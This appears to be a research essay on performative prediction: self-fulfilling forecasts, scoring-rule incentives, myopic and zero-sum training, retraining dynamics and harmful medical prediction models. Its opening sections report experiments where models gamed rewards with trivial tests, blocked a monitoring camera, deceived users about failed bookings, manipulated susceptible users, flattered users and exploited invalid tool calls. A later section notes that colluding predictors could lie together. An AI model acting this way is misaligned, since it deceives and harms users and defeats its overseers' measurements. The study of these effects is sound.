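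The 2020 experiments used tiny learners, but later ones studied similar questions in language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passes them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the problem, so the model could make the second task easy by writing correct but trivial tests.

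The experiment compared two kinds of training, with ten random seeds each. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the test cases with the later reward for the code, while myopic training did not. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The myopic model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both kinds of training sometimes produced trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

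This supports the credit argument in a much larger system than the 2020 ones, although the task had only two steps. The experimenters also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training could improve it, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

An experiment in a small grid world allowed longer sequences of actions. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent pushed in one box, as intended, when training counted only the next step's reward and included some guidance about which moves were promising. When training also counted later rewards, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

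Myopic training stopped working when later results affected the score indirectly. In a task about loan applications, the experimenters scored the model's first step by letting a frozen model finish the task and measuring the outcome. The trained model learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen one. Population-based training undermines myopia in a similar way, because a learner's score at the end of an interval includes the results of its earlier actions.

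### Training on users' reactions

A language model trained on users' reactions has another way to influence how people score it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings, including therapy and travel booking.

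Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since the user couldn't see the error. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use only in users who would reward it, even when they made up just 2 per cent of users. Safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

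The model was rewarded for most of these behaviours in the same answer, so they don't show a model preparing easier inputs for itself. In the closest case, users asked whether to try something harmful. The model learned to encourage them, because the simulated users then had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. Training over as many as ten steps didn't significantly increase the harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

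Some of the reasoning these models wrote out before answering described manipulating users, usually justified as being for the users' own good. This is the closest these experiments come to showing a plan for influencing people. But Williams and colleagues point out that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million past replies from Meta's AI assistant to predict which ones would receive a heart emoji from users. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each on at least a million live user prompts.

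The other two versions received 9.7 and 28 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored them. Hearts were still rare, rising from 1.0 per thousand replies to roughly 1.1 and 1.3. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 and 2.8 per cent, because users had often left hearts at the end of a conversation. Those two versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their helpfulness scores were 4 and 16 per cent lower.

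A goodbye can end the conversation and so change which messages the model receives next. But the reward model had learned from a fixed set of past reactions, so training didn't reward the goodbyes for that effect.

The coding company Cursor updates its model, Composer, from live users' reactions as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues; discussed in AI Beat, March 2026) describes how the model came to influence its own training data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool call. On tasks the model would probably fail, an invalid call therefore avoided a penalty, and training came to favour such calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

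The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the effect on the rate of edits and changed the reward. Both habits increased the reward immediately, so myopic training wouldn't have prevented them. The evidence is Cursor's own description of its product and doesn't include a controlled comparison.

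Companies can also act as an outer loop when they choose which version of a model to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the company's explanation (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI reported that the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, those results persuaded the company to launch it although some testers had found it slightly "off". OpenAI thus chose among whole models and favoured one that pleased its users, but its account gives no evidence that the model had first made those users easier to please.

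## The forecaster whose published number changes the outcome

Selection or reward led the learners in those experiments to exploit their influence. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how people would respond to every forecast would still have to decide which one to publish. Social scientists took up this problem in the 1950s because it seemed to limit what they could predict in public.

### Forecasts that come true once published

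In 1954 the political scientist Herbert Simon considered a pollster who wants to publish a correct election forecast. The forecast leads some voters to back whichever side is ahead and others to back the side that is behind. The pollster can adjust the figure for this before publishing it, but voters then react to the adjusted figure, which calls for another adjustment. Simon asked whether this was a vicious circle, in a passage that Sempere reprints in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*.

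He proved that it is not, as long as the result depends continuously on the forecast. The response function f then has a fixed point, and a forecast at that point needs no further adjustment. Grunberg and Modigliani reached the same conclusion for economics in *The Predictability of Social Events*, published the same year (1954). Both papers rely on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous rule turns every possible forecast into a possible result, the theorem implies that at least one forecast comes out unchanged. This also holds for forecasts made up of several numbers, such as the vote shares of five parties.

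Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found limits to this guarantee in markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity can also fail. Suppose people ignore any warning below 50 per cent, so that the event happens 80 per cent of the time, but take precautions at 50 per cent or above, which cuts the chance to 20 per cent. No single forecast is correct. But if a forecaster switches at random between 49.9 and 50 per cent, the event will happen about half the time, so the forecasts will be right on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* argues that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy is outcome indistinguishability,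 which means that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at the forecast probabilities. A series of forecasts can meet that standard without each one being a fixed point.

A forecast may come true and still change who wins, but Simon showed that at least one self-fulfilling forecast leaves the winner unchanged. Let I be the share of the vote a candidate would win without a published forecast, and suppose that a forecast of an exact tie sways no one, so that f(0.5) = I. If I is more than half, the curve lies above the line f(p) = p at 0.5. It cannot lie above that line at 1, so the two must meet at some forecast above 0.5, where the same candidate still wins. The curve may also meet the line below 0.5, where the forecast comes true and the other candidate wins.

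How strongly real voters respond to forecasts is hard to measure, because nobody can rerun an election without them. Sempere thinks it plausible that overconfident forecasts of a Clinton victory in 2016 lowered turnout and contributed to her defeat. Forecasts can also change the result by influencing officials. Shortly before that election, James Comey, then FBI director, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had been a factor in his decision to tell Congress.

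### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

Suppose that a candidate's chance of winning after a published forecast p is

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Voters exaggerate whatever lead they read about. A forecast of 60 per cent produces a 64.8 per cent chance of victory, and a forecast of 40 per cent produces 35.2. Suppose the candidate would win 60 per cent of the time if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster will still be right whether it announces certain victory or certain defeat. Both forecasts have an expected quadratic loss of zero, so the score doesn't favour either. A forecast of 50 per cent is also correct, but its expected loss is 0.25.

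Rubi and Johannes give the smaller-scale example of prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic or research partner. A high price suggests that the person is desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so either price could affect who gets in touch. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, has warned how bad self-confirming predictions can be. Such a prediction can be accurate even when the outcome it brings about is a disaster.

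If the scoring rule does break the tie, it may do so for reasons its designer never considered. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, with fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent. (Two of the paper's four authors, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, are the Johannes and Rubi of the Alignment Forum post.) The paper proves that a fixed point between others never has the best score, which rules out 60 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, 10 and 90 per cent tie with an expected loss of 0.09 each.

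Now suppose the newspaper also deducts one point from the loss whenever a run occurs. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still proper, and a forecaster that couldn't influence the outcome would behave as before. But the expected loss at a fixed point p is now p(1 − p) − p = −p², which is −0.01 at 10 per cent and −0.81 at 90, so the AI has a strong reason to forecast 90 per cent and cause the run.

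### When the best score comes from a false forecast

A forecaster who only wants a good score need not choose a fixed point at all. Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so that the public response is mild and the only fixed point is 0.4. The expected quadratic loss is

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The loss is lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting that the event certainly won't happen, although it then happens 20 per cent of the time. The average loss is 0.20 for this false report and 0.24 for the honest report of 40 per cent. Announcing zero is less accurate, but it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

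The distortion shrinks when the forecast has less influence. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the fixed point is still 0.4, but the best report is 0.35, and the event happens 38.75 per cent of the time. The distortion also depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it carries an infinite penalty for calling a possible event impossible. Under this rule, the best report in the first example is about 18 per cent, and the event happens about 29 per cent of the time.

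Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one for which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. In their model, the forecaster knows the response function f and maximises its score. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has that probability as its only fixed point but under which a different forecast scores better. The proof starts from f(p) = p, where every forecast is accurate and the forecaster can pick one that scores better than the chosen point. Weakening the influence very slightly leaves the chosen point as the only fixed point but barely changes the scores, so the other forecast still scores better although it is no longer accurate.

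They also prove that if nature draws f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. The reason is that the slope of the quadratic loss, 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p), must be zero at such a report. At a fixed point the first term is zero, so the second must be zero too. That happens only by coincidence, when the forecast has no influence at exactly that point or the fixed point is exactly one half.

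The size of the error depends on both the rule and the strength of the influence. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p. For any proper rule, a forecaster who announces p when the truth is q expects to score G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Substituting f(p) for q and setting the slope to zero gives, for an optimal report short of certainty,

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

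If the slope of f is never steeper than L, the error is therefore at most L/2 under the quadratic rule and at most about 0.22L under the logarithmic rule. With L = 0.5, these limits are 25 and 11 percentage points, and the error in the logarithmic example above equals its limit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for any number of outcomes. When L is below 1, they also bound the distance between the best report and the fixed point. That bound contains the factor L/(1 − L), so it grows quickly as L approaches 1.

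The formula implies that, for events with two outcomes, the error can be kept small by choosing G so that G′ is always small compared with G″. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, and a large enough K makes the error as small as desired. To keep it within one percentage point when L = 0.5, K has to be at least 50. But the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to G″, so with K = 50 a mistake when the true probability is two thirds is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained with such a rule might predict much worse near one half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. They prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The score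 also rises with p under the exponential rule, so the forecaster still has a reason to prefer some fixed points to others.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For weak influence, the smallest error any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to L. A forecast of three probabilities can move in more than one direction, including along a contour on which the honest score G stays constant. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which moving the forecast along this contour pushes the outcome towards probabilities with a higher score. Whatever the rule, the forecaster gains more from this push than it loses by misreporting.

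They ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. For two outcomes they used straight-line response functions, and the theoretical limits were exact up to a slope of 0.5. At higher slopes the largest error fell, because f was approaching the line on which every forecast comes true. For five outcomes they generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best report for 948 of them, abandoning the rest after two minutes each. The distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the sum of squared differences) averaged 0.10, and the report's distance from the fixed point averaged 0.15. The location of the fixed point predicted the error somewhat better than the strength of the forecast's influence did. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common, though the simulations were highly simplified and a real forecaster would rarely know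 f so well.

### Training that ends at a fixed point

These theorems concern a forecaster that already maximises its score by every available means, including its influence on the outcome. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't directly produce this behaviour, because it leaves out the term for that influence. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) names this omission after the stop-gradient operation in machine-learning software, which uses a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when calculating gradients.

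In the example with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, gradient descent on the quadratic loss follows the average slope 2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.4. A forecaster that starts at 0 therefore moves up to 0.4 and stays there. Its expected loss rises from 0.20 to 0.24, so training worsens its score while bringing its forecast into line with the event's actual probability. Retraining repeatedly on the outcomes that each new version influences can converge in the same way.

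As with the bank, when there are several fixed points, the starting point determines which one the forecast reaches. With f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, a forecast that starts at 60 per cent rises towards certain victory, and one that starts at 40 per cent falls towards certain defeat. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than maximising the score because nothing chooses the fixed point to serve a goal, but an arbitrary initial setting still decides the election.

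The result also depends on how training estimates the slope. Training by trial and error brings the forecast's influence on the outcome back into the estimate. So does a search over learning algorithms that keeps whichever one accumulates the highest score, much like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Oesterheld and colleagues add that training may fail to converge, and that a model trained with the right incentives may still pursue some other objective on new questions.

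No-regret learning also leads to honest forecasts if regret is defined the right way. Regret measures how much better an adviser would have done than the learner. Suppose the adviser knows how the public will respond to the learner's forecast p and is scored on the outcome that p produces. The best advice is then f(p), and under the quadratic rule the learner's expected regret is (p − f(p))². Announcing zero in the earlier example therefore incurs an expected regret of 0.04 every time, despite its excellent score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average regret goes to zero in the long run exactly when average prediction error does. The forecasts may never converge, since they could keep moving between fixed points. If the adviser is instead scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused, the learner can eliminate regret only by finding the score-maximising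 forecast, whether or not that forecast is honest.

A prediction market can weaken the incentive by dividing influence among many traders. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader submits a forecast, the public sees an average weighted by the traders' capital, and a proper scoring rule scores each trader separately. A trader with one hundredth of the capital has one hundredth of the influence on the published figure, but receives the full penalty for a misreport. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the quadratic rule, a single trader announces 0 per cent. Two equal traders each announce 30 per cent, ten announce 38.9 per cent and a hundred announce 39.9 per cent, close to the fixed point of 40 per cent.

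One large trader can still distort the published figure even if every small trader accurately forecasts the resulting probability. The model also assumes that everyone knows f and that traders affect the event only through the published average. The Polymarket traders who could move the price of Bitcoin had another way to influence the outcome, so spreading the capital more evenly would not have removed their incentive to do so.

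### Warnings that defeat themselves

A forecast can also fail because people believe it. In the Bible, Jonah foretells the destruction of Nineveh, its people repent, and the city survives. Something similar happened with the 2014 Ebola projection, which an account quoted by Sempere describes as a gross overestimate. But the international response removed the condition on which the projection rested, so the outcome didn't show that the projection was wrong.

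Suppose publishing a forecast p makes the chance of an epidemic passing a million cases f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If people expect no danger, they do nothing and the chance is 90 per cent. An epidemiologist who publishes that figure causes enough alarm to cut the chance to 18 per cent, and looks badly wrong. The only accurate forecast is 50 per cent, because it causes just enough alarm to bring the chance down to 50 per cent. Gradient training would settle on this forecast, and in this symmetrical case a forecaster maximising the quadratic score would choose it too. The public would then face nearly three times the risk it faces after the inaccurate forecast of 90 per cent.

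A warning that prevents the outcome it predicts may also reduce the forecaster's future influence. If a teacher tells a student that she will fail, and she studies harder and passes, the next student may ignore the same warning. Officials who spend money on precautions have a similar problem, because voters see the expense but not the disaster it prevented.

The same announcement can make one prediction come true and another fail. If a famous investor says that a share is cheap and its price will rise, followers buy it and the price rises. But the higher price leaves less profit for later buyers, so a prediction that followers will earn unusually high returns may fail because it was announced.

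One way to judge such forecasters fairly is to score only the forecasts that nobody has read, an idea behind the counterfactual oracle. Another is to make the forecast conditional. The teacher can say that the student will pass if she studies for three hours a day, and the epidemiologist can publish separate figures for an epidemic with and without a larger response. Because these forecasts specify the reaction, readers cannot falsify them by reacting. But only one of the conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other forecast, and a predictor can exploit this.

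### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies a decision-maker who asks for a forecast under each available action and then picks the action with the best forecast. Conditioning on the action removes the predictor's influence over what happens after the choice, but the predictor can still influence the choice itself. Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, restated here in medical terms. Treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent. A doctor who doesn't know these rates asks a predictor about both treatments, gives the one with the higher forecast, and scores that treatment's forecast with the logarithmic rule.

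If the predictor reports its true estimates, the doctor chooses A, and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it reports that A cures only 20 per cent, the doctor chooses B, whose results are easier to predict because most patients stay ill, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast about A doesn't lower the score, because no patient receives A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive to misreport if the doctor always picks the treatment with the best forecast. A rule that rewarded cures directly could do so, but its designer would have to specify how good every outcome is, which people hoped to avoid by using an oracle.

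Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and score them against each other. Each one receives its ordinary score on the chosen action minus the average score of its rivals, so the scores always sum to zero. The doctor follows an "optimistic" rule and gives the treatment with the highest forecast from any predictor. The table shows the expected scores for two predictors.

| Reports | Treatment given | First predictor | Second predictor |
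|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| The first claims that A cures 20 per cent | A | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| The first claims that B cures 90 per cent | B | −1.19 | 1.19 |
| Both claim that A cures 20 per cent | B | 0 | 0 |

Steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment no longer helps a predictor, because it raises both predictors' ordinary scores equally and the gains cancel. When both understate A, either can gain 0.22 by reporting accurately, which leads the doctor to choose A. Both understating A is therefore not an equilibrium (a set of reports from which no predictor can gain by changing only its own).

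The general proof works in the same way. In any equilibrium, every predictor expects a score of zero. If one predictor exaggerated an inferior action until it looked better than the best action really is, a rival could earn a positive score by reporting honestly on the inferior action, without changing the choice. If a predictor understated the best action, an honest rival could get it chosen and also earn a positive score. Both cases contradict the equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best action and all predictors report honestly on it. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

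Predictors have no strict incentive to be honest about rejected actions, although a rival may be able to exploit an extreme lie. A decision-maker who wants reliable forecasts for other actions can choose at random among the actions that seem acceptable. Earlier methods had to give every action some chance of being chosen, even terrible ones, but Hudson's method can exclude the disastrous ones. Another variant always chooses an action on which the predictors disagree. In theory, this makes them honest about every action, but the slightest error by one predictor can make the choice arbitrary.

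The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, so a predictor can still influence what he orders there. It might forecast that he won't enjoy his meal, which leads him to choose something cheap. More detail makes the list very long, but the decision-maker can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half contains the better option. A thousand actions require only about ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that this search preserves the incentive for honesty.

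Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favoured actions with a high forecast benefit. Hudson deliberately included each forecast's effect on the user's choice in the training, so that ordinary training would reward manipulation. Under ordinary training, the model became very accurate about the actions the user chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and benefit kept rising.

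A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training a model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as removing its influence from the training signal. Comparing two different forecasts from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network, worked faster and better. Hudson suggests this led the user to try a wider range of actions.

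The main theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information and make different mistakes, so an optimistic rule tends to favour actions that one of them has overestimated. The experiment with two different forecasts gives some evidence that the method tolerates disagreement, but only in a small artificial world. The zero-sum score also relies on the predictors competing with each other. If two predictors shared an aim outside the score, they could lie together without lowering their combined total, and the doctor would have no honest rival to expose them.

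## The learner that does not know it affects its data

The forecasters in Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems know how the public will respond and choose their announcements accordingly. A learner can steer events without knowing this, and without gaining anything from steering them, if it treats the results of its own announcements as ordinary evidence about the world.

### A machine with two possible announcements

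Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, described a minimal case in a comment under Maxwell's post. In each round a machine announces one of two outcomes, A or B. If it announces A, then A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it announces B, then B always happens. The machine does not model this effect. It assumes that every round is an independent draw with the same unknown probability of A, and it estimates that probability from past outcomes by Bayesian inference.

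The machine chooses its announcements by sampling from its beliefs, so if it gives A a probability of 70 per cent, it announces A in 70 per cent of rounds. Sampling seems more natural for a long prediction than for a question with two possible answers, and Kosoy was thinking of a machine that predicts something like the next president's inauguration speech. Such a machine couldn't list a probability for every possible speech, and the most likely speech might be very untypical, since each one has a tiny probability.

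Suppose the machine announces B in a share q of rounds. B then happens in a share

q + 0.01(1 − q),

which is larger than q unless q is already 1. If the announcements settled at any share of B below 1, the outcomes would contain slightly more B than that, and a machine that learns from outcomes would have to follow them. Kosoy therefore claims that it ends up announcing B practically all the time, provided that its initial beliefs don't rule out any range of probabilities.

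The speed depends heavily on how much weight the machine gives old data. If its developers refit it on the latest period alone, each refit multiplies the share of A by 0.99. The share halves in about 69 refits and falls from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent in about 390. Kosoy's own machine gives every past round equal weight, so its share of A after n rounds is roughly proportional to n^(−0.01), and halving that share takes 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many rounds. Her claim is about the limit, and with so slight an imbalance this machine would never get near it. If A came true only half the time after being announced, halving its share would take four times as many rounds.

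If both announcements always came true, there would be no systematic drift, and early luck would decide the result. The process would then be Pólya's urn, in which somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of each colour eventually settles, but it can do so at any value. For a machine that starts with no preference among the possible probabilities of A, every final share of A is equally likely.

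In Kosoy's example, the machine's announcements come true at least 99 per cent of the time at every stage. The machine doesn't represent itself, and nothing rewards it for making B happen. Bayesian updating favours hypotheses that fit the outcomes, whatever caused those outcomes. Maxwell had expected that a predictor that models itself as one more object in the world would not search for self-fulfilling answers. Kosoy's machine never searches for one, but it still arrives at one.

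Kosoy acknowledged that realistic learning algorithms don't perform Bayesian inference. She thought that the same feedback would probably appear in any algorithm that can find the truth within a large space of hypotheses. (She treated hypotheses that are themselves agents as a separate danger.)

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually retrain their models when the data changes, as Cursor did with Composer, even when the models caused the change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the effects of such retraining in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

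They write θ for the adjustable numbers in a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use it. A model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), the data it brings about. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it brought about itself, so that retraining on those data returns the same model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on a data point z, then

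- θ* is optimal if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ);
- θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ*).

The test for optimality scores each candidate model on the data that model would produce, while the test for stability scores every candidate on the data that θ* produces. For a single public forecast under the quadratic rule, the stable forecasts are the fixed points of f. The optimal forecast has the best expected score, but the forecast itself may be false.

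Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time after a forecast of 50 per cent, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 62.5 per cent, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. The optimal forecast is 66.7 per cent, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3 per cent of the time.

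Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. (The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.) The loss must curve upwards by at least γ, so that it has a clear minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

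ε < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Updating by single gradient steps also converges, under a somewhat stricter condition.

For one forecast under the quadratic rule, β and γ are equal and ε is the steepest slope of f, so the condition requires that slope to be less than 1. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, each round of retraining halves the distance to the fixed point at 0.4. In Kosoy's model the slope is 0.99, just below the limit, so the share of A falls by only 1 per cent at each refit.

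Retraining may fail if any of these requirements is dropped. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

The S-shaped response to election forecasts, f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, also breaks the condition, because its slope at 0.5 is 1.5. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is stable in the formal sense, since retraining would return it unchanged. But a forecaster who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.648, 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899, and then to about 0.97. Each time, the forecaster corrects what looks like an underestimate, and the correction raises the candidate's chances again, even though the forecaster has no interest in who wins.

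Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, when influence is weak and the loss is well behaved, every stable model lies close to every optimal one. Retraining then comes close to the lowest prediction error that any model could achieve. Their theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would be false if the audience had stopped trusting the forecaster. It also measures only prediction error, but the effect of deploying a model matters more to a patient than the model's accuracy. The theory cannot define that effect because, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024), it doesn't include the case in which nobody deploys a model.

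### A medical model that does harm and stays accurate

Doctors use statistical models to predict how patients will fare, and hospitals often base treatment rules on these predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them.

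Researchers use the hospital's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital now gives it only to patients who don't benefit from it.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not affect survival among patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it from 20 to 40 per cent among those with fast-growing ones.

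| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone receives radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours receive it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the usual measure of discrimination, a model's ability to tell apart patients with different outcomes. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises because twenty more patients die within six months, which widens the gap between the two groups.

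Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the model divides patients into two groups, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital reserves a treatment for patients with good forecasts, and the treatment doesn't harm either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. This is true however well the model discriminated on the old records, so good results in a validation study don't protect against harm. In their simulations, which used no patient data, harmful models of this kind appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

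*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical case, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then worsen without it. If the technology later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer gives them ECMO.

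### Why an accuracy check misses the harm

An increase in the AUC doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. If the radiotherapy hospital had previously treated no one, and had begun treating a good-prognosis group that benefited, the AUC would also have risen. To interpret the change, an evaluator has to know what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out all the combinations under their assumptions:

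| New rule | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good forecasts | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with good forecasts | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

They offer this as a way to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without proper evaluation, and they don't recommend it for new models.

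Doctors would be wrong to withdraw some of the models in the last row. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. A hospital then gives the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Forecasts of low risk can also be self-defeating, with worse results for patients. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how seemingly accurate forecasts of low risk from pneumonia can mislead decisions about which patients need care.

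A different standard is calibration, which requires, for example, that 40 per cent of the patients to whom a model gives a 40 per cent chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference. Deploying a model that stays calibrated has therefore not helped patients. The radiotherapy model does not stay calibrated, since it forecasts 40 per cent survival for patients of whom only 20 per cent now survive.

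An alert hospital could learn from that failure, because the forecast of 40 per cent is the survival rate from before the rule changed. But the usual response to lost calibration is to retrain the model. A model retrained on the latest patients forecasts 20 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital still withholds radiotherapy from these patients, and 20 per cent survive. The new model is calibrated and performatively stable, but the harmful rule remains in force. Stricter statistical tests wouldn't help, since a predictor that shapes its data can still pass the tests in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

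The data don't show what would have happened to the same kind of patient under the other treatment. Doctors normally learn from a bad prognosis by comparing it with the outcome. But according to BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021), this kind of retrospective study doesn't work for self-fulfilling predictions because they always come true.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers can see the model's forecasts and then compare how the two groups' patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, about 40 per cent of patients would survive with the caregivers who used the model and 50 per cent with the others. The trial measures survival, so it would detect the harm regardless of the AUC. Comparing a hospital's results before and after deployment is easier but less reliable, because other policies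 and survival trends may have changed at the same time. Where a cluster trial isn't feasible, smaller clinical studies may be the next best option.

Researchers can also build a model that predicts each patient's outcome with and without the treatment. Such a model would have shown that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours. But to build one, they need either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes.

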